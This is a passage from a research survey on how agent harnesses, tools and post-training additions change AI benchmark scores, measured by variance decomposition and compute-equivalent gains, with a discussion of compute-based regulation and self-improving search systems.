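where y is the score of model m in harness h on run r, and μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α(m) is the difference between μ and that model's average over all harnesses. The harness effect β(h) is the difference between μ and that harness's average over all models. The interaction γ(m, h) is how far a particular pair's average lies above or below what those two effects predict. It is positive when a model and a harness suit each other unusually well. The last term, ε, is noise, the variation between repeated runs of the same pair.

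The two Opus models on CORE-Bench make a convenient example. Their four scores (42, 78, 51 and 42) average 53.25. Opus 4.5 averages 60.0 and Opus 4.1 averages 46.5, so their model effects are +6.75 and −6.75. By coincidence, Claude Code also averages 60.0 and CORE-Agent 46.5, so the harness effects are the same size. Without any interaction, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code would score

53.25 + 6.75 + 6.75 = 66.75

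It scored 78, so the interaction is +11.25. Opus 4.1 in Claude Code was predicted to score 53.25 but scored 42, an interaction of −11.25.

The squared effects, summed over the four scores, are 182.25 for the model (21% of the total), 182.25 for the harness (21%) and 506.25 for the interaction (58%). Most of the variation here comes from the pairing of model and harness, so neither choice has a large effect that holds regardless of the other.

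When each pair of model and harness has only one score, noise can't be separated from the interaction between the two. CORE-Bench has 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's drop of about 9 points amounts to four tasks. Researchers have to run the same pair several times to measure the noise.

### How similar the models are

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the model matters much more than the harness. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each, at a cost of more than $300,000. They ran each model in Terminus-2 and in its maker's own harness (Codex for GPT, Claude Code for Claude and Gemini CLI for Gemini). They then estimated the effect of each model and each harness, adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark.

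On a scale from 0 to 1, model effects ranged from −0.216 for GPT-5-nano to +0.235 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a spread of 0.451. Harness effects ranged from −0.042 for Terminus-2 to +0.045 for Codex, a spread of 0.087. The spread was 5.2 times as wide for models as for harnesses.

That ratio depends heavily on one very small model, GPT-5-nano. Leaving out its effect reduces the model spread to 0.237, or 2.7 times the harness spread. The three flagship models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) span only 0.106, not much more than the harnesses. A customer choosing between flagship models could thus gain almost as much from choosing the right harness as from choosing the right model.

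Results from Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, follow the same pattern. They ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 practical tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting application documents. Programs checked the finished files and gave partial credit for completed parts. The table shows six of the ten models:

| Model | Worst harness | Best harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
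| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5 (Nanobot) | 69.5 (Claude Code) | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 6.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 59.6 (Hermes) | 7.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 61.8 (Nanobot) | 70.3 (OpenCode) | 8.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 39.2 |

The gap was between 5.0 and 9.5 points for all ten models except Qwen. The researchers traced part of Qwen's trouble to choosing unsuitable tools and not continuing the task after a failed tool call was corrected.

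The ten models' average scores across the seven harnesses differ by up to 17.9 points, while the harnesses' averages across the ten models differ by up to 7.2. But Gemma and Qwen are much weaker than the other eight models. Without them, the differences are up to 4.9 points between models and 4.3 between harnesses. By the formula, the model accounts for 31% of the variation in those eight models' scores and the harness for 28%. The other 41% is a mix of interaction and noise, which can't be separated because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once.

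Models with higher average scores varied less from harness to harness (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). This agrees with the CAIS results, in which the smallest GPT-5.4 model gained the most from Codex.

Wang and colleagues tested five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, running each model-harness pair three times so they could measure noise separately. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and noise for 18%. Here too, the relative effects of model and harness depended on which models the comparison included. On questions about long patient histories, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness across all five models, but less across the three models in the paper's main comparison.

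### What each harness is compared with

How much a harness seems to help depends on what it is compared with, and many of the largest published gaps use HAL's generalist harness as the baseline. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites HAL results for 50 software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of them in SWE-agent, a harness made for this kind of work, and 34% in the generalist harness. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively. In the generalist harness, the model has to write Python code for every action, even a web search. Gundlach and colleagues, who used the same data, point out that a baseline with no tools would have made nearly any harness look impressive.

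The choice of baseline also matters on SWE-Bench Pro. Zhang and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, the benchmark's standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points. CAIS measured the same model at 51.4% in Terminus-2. Against that baseline, Claude Code's advantage would be only about 4 points, though the runs are not exactly alike because CAIS also blocked some ways of finding the answers online.

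Shi and colleagues' results have a different limitation. Each company's harness ran only that company's models, so the study can't show how Claude would do in Codex. The harness effects really measure how much each family gained over Terminus-2, which was 8.7 points for GPT models in Codex, 4.2 for Claude models in Claude Code and 0.5 for Gemini models in Gemini CLI. Their formula also has no interaction term. Adding up the published effects gives these predicted average scores for the flagship models:

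| Model | Terminus-2 | Maker's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.9% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.5% | 67.0% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gap between best and worst is 10.6 points in Terminus-2 and only 2.4 in the companies' own products. A buyer who compared the models only in Terminus-2 would therefore overestimate how much they differ in those products.

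A company's harness does not necessarily help other companies' models. Shi and colleagues also selected 82 especially hard tasks, called Harbor-Index, and ran nine models on them. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had also been in the larger comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. They also ran six models from other companies in Claude Code. Three did worse there than in Terminus-2, two did the same, and one did slightly better. These are single runs in which one task is worth 1.2 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

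Terminus-2 is at a disadvantage partly because it has no built-in tools for searching the web or viewing images. On matched tasks, agents ran out of time without answering in 42% of runs in Terminus-2 and 26% of runs in the other harnesses.

### Accuracy and cost

Gundlach and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Shi and colleagues partly because Gundlach's team asked about value for money. Their data come from HAL, which records what every run costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes HAL's original 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Before that, testers had run four or more of the models listed in the paper with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks. HAL covered 18 models by the time Gundlach and colleagues used it.

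They converted each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), which makes a rise from 94% to 95% count for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. Then they predicted this number from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

This method favours the harness over the model in two ways. Better models usually cost more, so price accounts for part of the difference between models before the model's identity enters the calculation. Most of the specialised harnesses also ran on only one benchmark, so the calculation can fit each one's effect to that benchmark, but it must give each model the same effect on every benchmark. The result therefore does not mean that a customer with a fixed harness and a large budget would gain little from a better model.

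In the most extreme cases, moving from the generalist harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold drop equals roughly two years of progress. Most specialised harnesses also raised accuracy, but some did so only by using many more tokens. Some of the specialised harnesses' success may also come from design choices that suit one benchmark and would not help elsewhere.

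A harness can greatly change how many tokens a model uses while hardly changing its accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, but each model's success rate differed by at most 8 percentage points, and chance could explain all but the largest of those differences. Each harness also had a typical way of failing, such as idling until time ran out, that was the same for both models.

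Spending more does not reliably improve results. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 2.97 times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw but fully completed fewer tasks.

### How the task changes the result

On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, a specialised harness that lets the model debug its own code made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of research questions, a specialised harness helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the harness changed, compared with 50% if the order were random.

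Among the medical tasks, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for 40% of the variation in scores on questions about long patient histories. On tasks such as screening patients for clinical trials, agents rarely succeeded, and noise accounted for 40% of the variation, slightly more than the model did. No harness was best throughout. Wang and colleagues compared the top two harnesses for each of 20 combinations of model and task type, and the lead was statistically clear in only two.

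The measured effect of a harness also depends on how success is defined. Yao and colleagues found that models got 80% or more of the credit on about half of the 274 tasks but fully completed only a quarter. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score varied little between harnesses, but its full-completion rate varied by 9.1 points. GLM-5.3's full-completion rate varied by 13.5 points. Choosing the best harness for each model, instead of one harness for all, raised the full-completion rate on new tasks by about 2.6 points and left average scores almost unchanged.

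In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna had to collect application documents from an email record. One person had sent a revised CV and a declaration that was still valid. In the Hermes harness, the model saved only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the person an unnecessary reminder. It then checked the files it had saved and found nothing wrong. In Goose, the same model kept both documents. An employer would have to find and fix such mistakes, which can't be seen in an average score.

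The harness often determines whether an agent answers at all. For two types of medical task, Wang and colleagues compared how often agents produced an answer with how well they did on questions answered in every harness. In eight of ten cases, scores on these shared questions differed between harnesses by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while answer rates differed by as much as 0.54. With one model, 50 of 96 medical calculation runs in the ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour limit. Much of a harness's benefit can therefore come from getting the model to finish on time and submit its work, without improving its reasoning.

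Wang and colleagues also built a harness in which they could turn off one part at a time. Without its summaries of old text, most long browser tasks ended early, as the earlier memory experiments suggested. Removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks from 18% to nearly zero, because the model ended its attempts much sooner. Qwen3.6-35B's success rate on browser tasks did not change without the tool.

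The largest waste came from hiding the tools behind a search function, a common way to save space in the context window. The models found a tool and then tried to call it by name, but the harness accepted calls only through a separate command. This happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 runs on medical calculations. Qwen used three times as many tokens and scored the same.

### Ranking models and ranking complete systems

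If the best harness depends on the model, a leaderboard may say little about the models themselves. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this with HAL data and the Harbor-Index results. They define the reliability of a ranking as

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

A good fit between model and harness is signal for someone choosing a complete system, because it is part of what they are buying, but noise for someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

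On the nine HAL benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. A leaderboard that is excellent for choosing a product can therefore be a poor way to compare models.

Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction) / n)

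where V is variance and n is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal and the benchmark uses two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. With four harnesses the limit rises to 0.80. Hardy and colleagues calculate that unlimited tasks would improve the HAL model rankings by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helps much more, and would raise the projected reliability of an overall model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

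The combined data could not show whether models or harnesses cause more variation overall, but they suggested, with 84% probability, that harnesses have more influence than models on which tasks an agent solves. A model can therefore get the same total score in two harnesses while solving different tasks in each.

CORE-Bench had the most consistent model rankings across harnesses of all nine benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues had data on 34 model settings there, and a change of harness is less likely to reorder models that differ widely in ability. Opus 4.1's fall from first to last was among four closely related Claude models. The same effect makes the model look so important in the full set of Harbor results.

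### The case for disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can fairly compare two models' scores on long tasks without knowing which harnesses produced them. They base this on the stronger claim that, among models of similar ability, the harness often affects scores at least as much as the model does.

Zhang and colleagues make a theoretical argument from control engineering that recovering from errors depends on the harness, because a model learns about an error only if the harness reports it. They conclude that no better model can make up for missing feedback. That goes too far, because a better model can compensate for a great deal, as when GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same bare harness on ARC-AGI-3.

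Another experiment tested three models in three harnesses on 100 software repairs, with two runs of each combination. The minimal harness kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one shortened the history, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failures. The full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
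|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance of each model's scores across harnesses and the variance of each harness's scores across models. The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance across models.

The design made this outcome likely. Zhang and colleagues picked three models within 0.8 points of each other on a coding leaderboard and built three harnesses to differ. They count six cases in which two models swapped ranks between harnesses, but three of those depend on a lead of half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs. The experiment shows that better checking and recovery can raise a fixed model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, but it can't measure how much harnesses differ in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues do not claim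 that the 7.8 ratio is universal.

They say that a test on long tasks with comparable models would count against their claim if model variance were larger than harness variance. The headline result of Shi and colleagues doesn't meet these conditions, because GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Pro are far from comparable. The three flagship models are closer. Their predicted scores in the earlier table give an average model variance of 9.9 squared points and an average harness variance of 7.8. This is slight evidence against the claim that harnesses matter more, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that models and harnesses matter about equally. The test is imperfect because many of the 54 benchmarks contain short questions and the harness effects are averages over each company's strong and weak models.

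Results on the harder Harbor-Index tasks are clearer evidence against the stronger claim. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average model variance is 23.8 and the average harness variance is 8.4. A defender of the claim could reply that these models are not comparable either, because their best scores range from 13.4% to 28.0%.

The harness can change a score by more than the gap between two models, which is reason enough to disclose it. On Harbor-Index, GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.8 when both use Terminus-2 and when each uses its maker's harness. But a table that listed GPT-5.5's score from Terminus-2 (19.5%) beside Opus 4.8's from Claude Code (20.7%) would put Opus ahead, and a reader who didn't know about the harnesses couldn't spot the error.

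Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score come with a "harness card" listing the tools, context limits, retry and stopping rules, output checks, and permissions. To compare models, they suggest that testers either use one harness for all of them or test at least two models in at least two harnesses and report how the harness's effect differs between models.

Using one harness for all models is cheaper, but it can favour some of them. Tests using CORE-Agent alone would have suggested that Opus 4.1 was better than Opus 4.5 at reproducing research. The HAL team had built its leaderboard on the assumption that one harness would work about equally well for all models. After that result, the team said it was considering changes, such as identifying harnesses that suit particular models. Gundlach and colleagues recommend choosing harnesses according to the purpose of the test. They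 say testers should use a product's own harness to predict how a model will perform in that product. To find out the most a model can do, they recommend trying several harnesses and reporting the best result.

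## How much of progress over time comes from outside the base model

Most of the studies so far compare harnesses at about the same date. The gain from tools and harnesses over several years is harder to measure, because the models improved too. One approach is to estimate how much extra training would have produced the same gain.

### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The calculation has four steps:

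1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the addition.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the addition.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the addition would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the addition helped as much as five times the training compute would have.

Their first example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that learned through fine-tuning to call a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and no tools, took about 3.1 × 10²³, or 20 times as many. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, so its gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. The comparison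 doesn't show how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match Toolformer.

On question answering, Toolformer beat only a model with 7 times its compute. On translation, it did not improve significantly, despite having a translation tool. The comparison is also a little unfair to GPT-3, which belongs to a different family of models, and it leaves out the compute used to build Toolformer's question-answering tool.

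The other estimates for tools, retrieval and agents vary just as much:

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 1 to more than 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT's browser | about 13 on long-form questions | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Retrieval added to a trained model (RETRO) | about 1 to 43 | under 3.3% | up to 1.1 times |
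| LATS, an agent program | more than 10 on short programming problems | none | about 80 times |

LATS has a model search a tree of possible actions and review its failed attempts. GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored plain GPT-4, which probably took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. RETRO's figure of 43 comes from a single collection of Wikipedia text, and retrieval hardly helped on two of the four collections tested.

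Sometimes there was no larger model to compare with. Davidson and colleagues then assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If multiplying compute by R adds D points, an addition worth d points has a gain of

R^(d / D)

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, ten times the compute added 15 points, and LATS scored 39 points higher than a simpler agent. At that rate, matching LATS's gain with compute alone would take 10^(39/15), or about 400, times as much. The line relating compute to score is based on only two data points, and Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain.

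The formula also explains why some published gains are very large. If extra training barely raises a score, D is close to zero, so the calculated gain is very large even if the tool added only a few points. The number is meaningless for work that no bare model can attempt, such as operating a website.

Davidson and colleagues took their results from other papers and ran no experiments themselves. Those papers' authors had reason to choose tests that made their methods look good. Davidson and colleagues also stress that most of the gains are narrow. More training improves almost everything, whereas a calculator might improve arithmetic as much as a fivefold increase in training compute and do nothing for translation.

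### A forecast and a newer estimate

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to derive a trend from these figures in their paper *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They were working with SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, and wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model would become as people added enhancements to it.

They reduced each gain to a guess for an "average task" and sorted the techniques into five categories. Overlapping techniques don't simply multiply, so they ranked the category totals from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and discounted each one more heavily than the last:

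total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.1296

By late 2023 their totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among several answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for agent programs and 16 for tools. Multiplying these together gives about 860 million, but the formula gives about 45,000. Tools contribute a factor of only 1.4, largely because they come last and are discounted most.

The resulting trend was a tenfold gain per year, though other discounts that Lifland and colleagues considered defensible gave annual gains from 4-fold to 40-fold. They ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously and recommend that future work track raw performance instead. They also expect diminishing returns for any one model, since no amount of added software would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

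A newer estimate concerns post-training rather than tools. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, examines OpenAI's first reasoning models, which learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It puts the gain at roughly 10 on three mathematics and science tests, for probably less than 20% more training compute. Data from Claude models suggest that the training itself and the longer thinking contributed about equally. The estimate depends on guesses about which earlier model each reasoning model was built from.

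### Coding scores across two generations

Scores on a single benchmark avoid the conversion into compute. Guo and colleagues collected results on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix 500 real bugs in Python projects. Leaving out Anthropic's own figure of 80.9% for Opus 4.5, which comes from a private harness, the lowest and highest scores for two generations of Claude models were these:

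| Model | Lowest-scoring harness | Highest-scoring harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 33.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 (2025) | 73.2% | 77.6% |

The highest score is 44.0 points above the lowest. If we change the harness first, it adds 20.0 points and the newer model adds the other 24.0. If we change the model first, it adds 39.6 points and the harness adds 4.4. The harness therefore accounts for either 45% or 10% of the progress, depending on the order.

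The two answers differ by 15.6 points, and either change could have delivered those points without the other. For example, a better harness could prevent some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistakes that a better model would also avoid. No measurement can assign such points to one cause. Averaging the two orders gives the harness 12.2 points, or 28%, but that split is only a convention. The harness's effect in points shrank partly because the later models had fewer errors left to fix, but the share of errors it removed also fell, from 30% in 2024 to 16% in 2025.

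The table has a more basic problem, which is that the harnesses in its two rows are not the same. The 33.6% comes from an early version of a harness called SWE-agent, and the 53.6% from PatchPilot, which has no score with the later models. Two harnesses do appear by name in both generations:

| Model | SWE-agent with added tools | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% |

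Here the harness adds 4.0 points if it changes first and 4.4 if it changes last, about 15% of the rise either way. So the large harness effect in 2024 depends on starting from a weak harness.

Even the 4.4-point difference may come from the base model rather than the harness. Opus 4 scored 73.2% and Opus 4.5 scored 77.6%, and in another harness, at medium reasoning effort, Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4 by 6.8 points.

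SWE-bench Verified is an imperfect measure too. Eight of its 500 tasks fail even with the official fix. The bugs and their fixes come from public projects, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. That would make progress in the models look larger than it was.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, allows a somewhat cleaner comparison. GPT-5 scored 35.2% in the Terminus 2 harness and 49.6% in Codex, while GPT-5.2 scored 54.0% and 62.9%. Going from GPT-5 in Terminus 2 to GPT-5.2 in Codex therefore adds 27.7 points. The harness accounts for 14.4 of them if it is changed before the model and 8.9 if it is changed after, or between about a third and a half. But GPT-5 could already run in Codex, so these points measure the benefit of choosing the better harness and are little evidence of whether harnesses improved over time.

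### One model through 35 harness releases

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, kept the model fixed and changed only the version of the harness to measure that improvement directly. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent from Alibaba, with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in all.

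The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with no statistically significant trend. Some of the earliest releases had the best score, 39%. Token use rose by over 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The opening prompt had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns, each of which sends the longer prompt again.

For example, version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same share of tasks, 26%, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents results to the model. Both changes had passed all the project's automated tests, which check whether the software runs, not how well the agent works.

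The experiment could easily have missed a small improvement. The two runs of a task gave different results 12.3% of the time, which implies a random error of about 2.5 points in each release's score. Chance alone would then spread the scores of 35 identical releases over roughly 10 points, and the actual spread was 16. The ten-minute limit on each task may also have lowered the later versions' scores, because they took more turns. Much of the developers' work, such as support for more languages, was never meant to fix more bugs.

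Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that harnesses improve steadily. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted about ten Qwen Code releases a week, including test versions, but these produced no measurable gain in bug repair. The 20-point difference among harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from different designs, and small revisions to one design may add much less.

### From the harness into the weights

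Some techniques start out in the prompt or harness and later become part of the model. In 2022, researchers found that models solved more problems when prompted to reason step by step, and Davidson and colleagues counted this as a prompting technique. Two years later, OpenAI trained its reasoning models to do it without the instruction, which made the instruction largely unnecessary, though the extra tokens used for reasoning still cost money.

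The same can happen with a coding harness. Suppose a harness reminds the model to run the tests after every edit. The developer then trains the next model inside that harness, with rewards for code that works. The new model learns to run the tests without the reminder, so the developer can delete it. The gain now counts as progress in the model, even though the idea came from the harness.

This process is the main reason to think that harness gains are temporary. It fits the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for a pattern in the history of AI in which methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge of the task. Epoch AI made a similar prediction about teams of agents in August 2025. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, many such teams depend on elaborate prompts, but this is unlikely to last because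 developers will train agents to work together.

The best evidence for this view comes from mini-SWE-agent, the bare harness of about 100 lines of code from the ProgramBench comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a far more elaborate harness. GPT-5.5 later scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

Other benchmarks give a different picture. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 scored only 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent, against 49.6% in Codex. Newer models vary as much:

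| Model | Lowest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Highest score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) | 20.8 |

Of the 20 models with scores in at least three harnesses, 14 had scores that varied by 10 points or more between harnesses. Claude and Gemini scored lowest in their own makers' harnesses, so any training they had in them did not make those harnesses the best choice here.

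In web browsing, a good harness has made up for more than a year of progress in models. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, GPT-4o (2024) scored 31.4% in the common BrowserGym harness and 54.6% in a specialised one called WebOperator. Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) scored 51.2% in BrowserGym. In its own specialised harness, Gemini 3 Pro reached 71.6%, a gain about as large as GPT-4o's.

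These public results used different settings, and Guo and colleagues warn against reading them as controlled experiments. Some high scores also took far more tokens. In Meta-Harness, whose design came from an automated search, Opus 4.6 read a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 79,000 in Terminus 2.

The two sides are partly describing different things, since individual gains may fade even though a gap between good and bad harnesses remains. Training can make a particular harness feature useless, but developers keep finding new ones that help. The minimal harness does well on bug repair, which is among the tasks that developers have trained on most. Looking up current facts should remain useful however developers train their models.

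There is little evidence on how much a single model could improve with years of work on its harness. Aaron Scher, who has studied the pace of AI software progress, points out that developers replace a base model in a little under a year and a flagship version of it within months. After that, it makes little sense to keep improving the software around the old one.

### Training compute and everything else

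Most accounts of overall AI progress divide it between training compute and software. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Software progress means that developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

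If the two multiply, software's share of progress is

log(software growth) / (log(software growth) + log(compute growth))

With tenfold software progress and fivefold compute growth, software's share is 59%. The ends of Epoch AI's range give 30% and 71%.

Other estimates differ even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match an earlier capability falls, and gets 16-fold or 60-fold a year depending on how it averages the data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. Different definitions explain some of the disagreement. Better training data may account for much of the progress, and Gundlach's figure leaves out at least part of that effect.

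None of these estimates separately measures the contribution of tools or harnesses. They concern training, and Epoch AI says they don't fully capture post-training either, because companies publish too little about it. If a new model also runs in a better harness, the harness's contribution may be included in the software figure, where nobody can separate it from the effects of better data or algorithms.

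The timing of a speedup in AI progress suggests that post-training has become more important. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year on its combined index of benchmarks before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Gains sped up at roughly the same time as reasoning models arrived and developers began using more reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these changes caused the speedup, but it fits the tenfold gain from reasoning. Both suggest that progress came more from changes to the models' weights than from the software around them.

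### Rules that depend on training compute

Some laws single out models by their training compute. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and few organisations can afford that much.

Additions after training weaken the link between compute and capability. Suppose a model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, half the 10²⁵ threshold, and someone fine-tunes it to use a tool with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On tasks where the tool helps, it performs like a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the fine-tuning used 0.1% of the original compute, it hardly changes the official total, and a new harness doesn't change it at all.

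Large-scale post-training can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at coding and search. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Post-training does count towards a compute threshold, and it was growing so fast that Epoch AI expected total compute to start rising again. Tools and harnesses are harder for a threshold to cover because people outside the company can add them after release, at little cost.

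Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test a model for dangerous capabilities with the best additions available, and treat the result as a lower bound. A test in a bare harness can badly underestimate a model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with its maker's memory features than without them.

They also propose a "safety buffer", where protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and its warning threshold was met if the model passed half the tasks. A company that runs the model on its own servers may need only a smaller buffer, because it can watch how customers use the model and cut off risky additions. It can no longer do this once it has published the weights.

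It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be. If a model stays in use for two years, the SaferAI forecast implies additions worth 100 times its training compute. The alternative discounts give a range from about 16 to 1,600 times, which is too wide to set a threshold. Repeated tests of the released model with new tools and harnesses would give a firmer basis, since they measure performance on the dangerous tasks directly, without converting anything into compute.

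## Systems that search for solutions or rewrite their own harness

Developers revised Qwen Code by hand over 35 releases, with no measurable gain in bug repair. Software can now write and test such revisions. If each improvement made the next one easier to find, the gains could compound even with a fixed model. Researchers have tried this in two ways, by having a model search for better solutions to a single problem and by having it rewrite a harness.

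### Searching for a better solution

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a language model propose changes to a program and keeps the changes that score well. Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and a scorer. Here the scorer would check for overlaps and add up the radii. The system then repeats four steps:

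1. It takes some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. The model writes a modified program.
3. Ordinary software runs the new program and scores the result.
4. The best correct programs go into the database.

The database also preserves some variety, because building only on the best program so far can leave the search stuck. Later programs can build on earlier ones while the model's weights stay fixed. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with TTT-Discover, which trains the model on the problem it is trying to solve.

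Open-source successors such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve normally ask the model for each candidate in a single request. The system in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses an agent that can run its own experiments before it submits a candidate.

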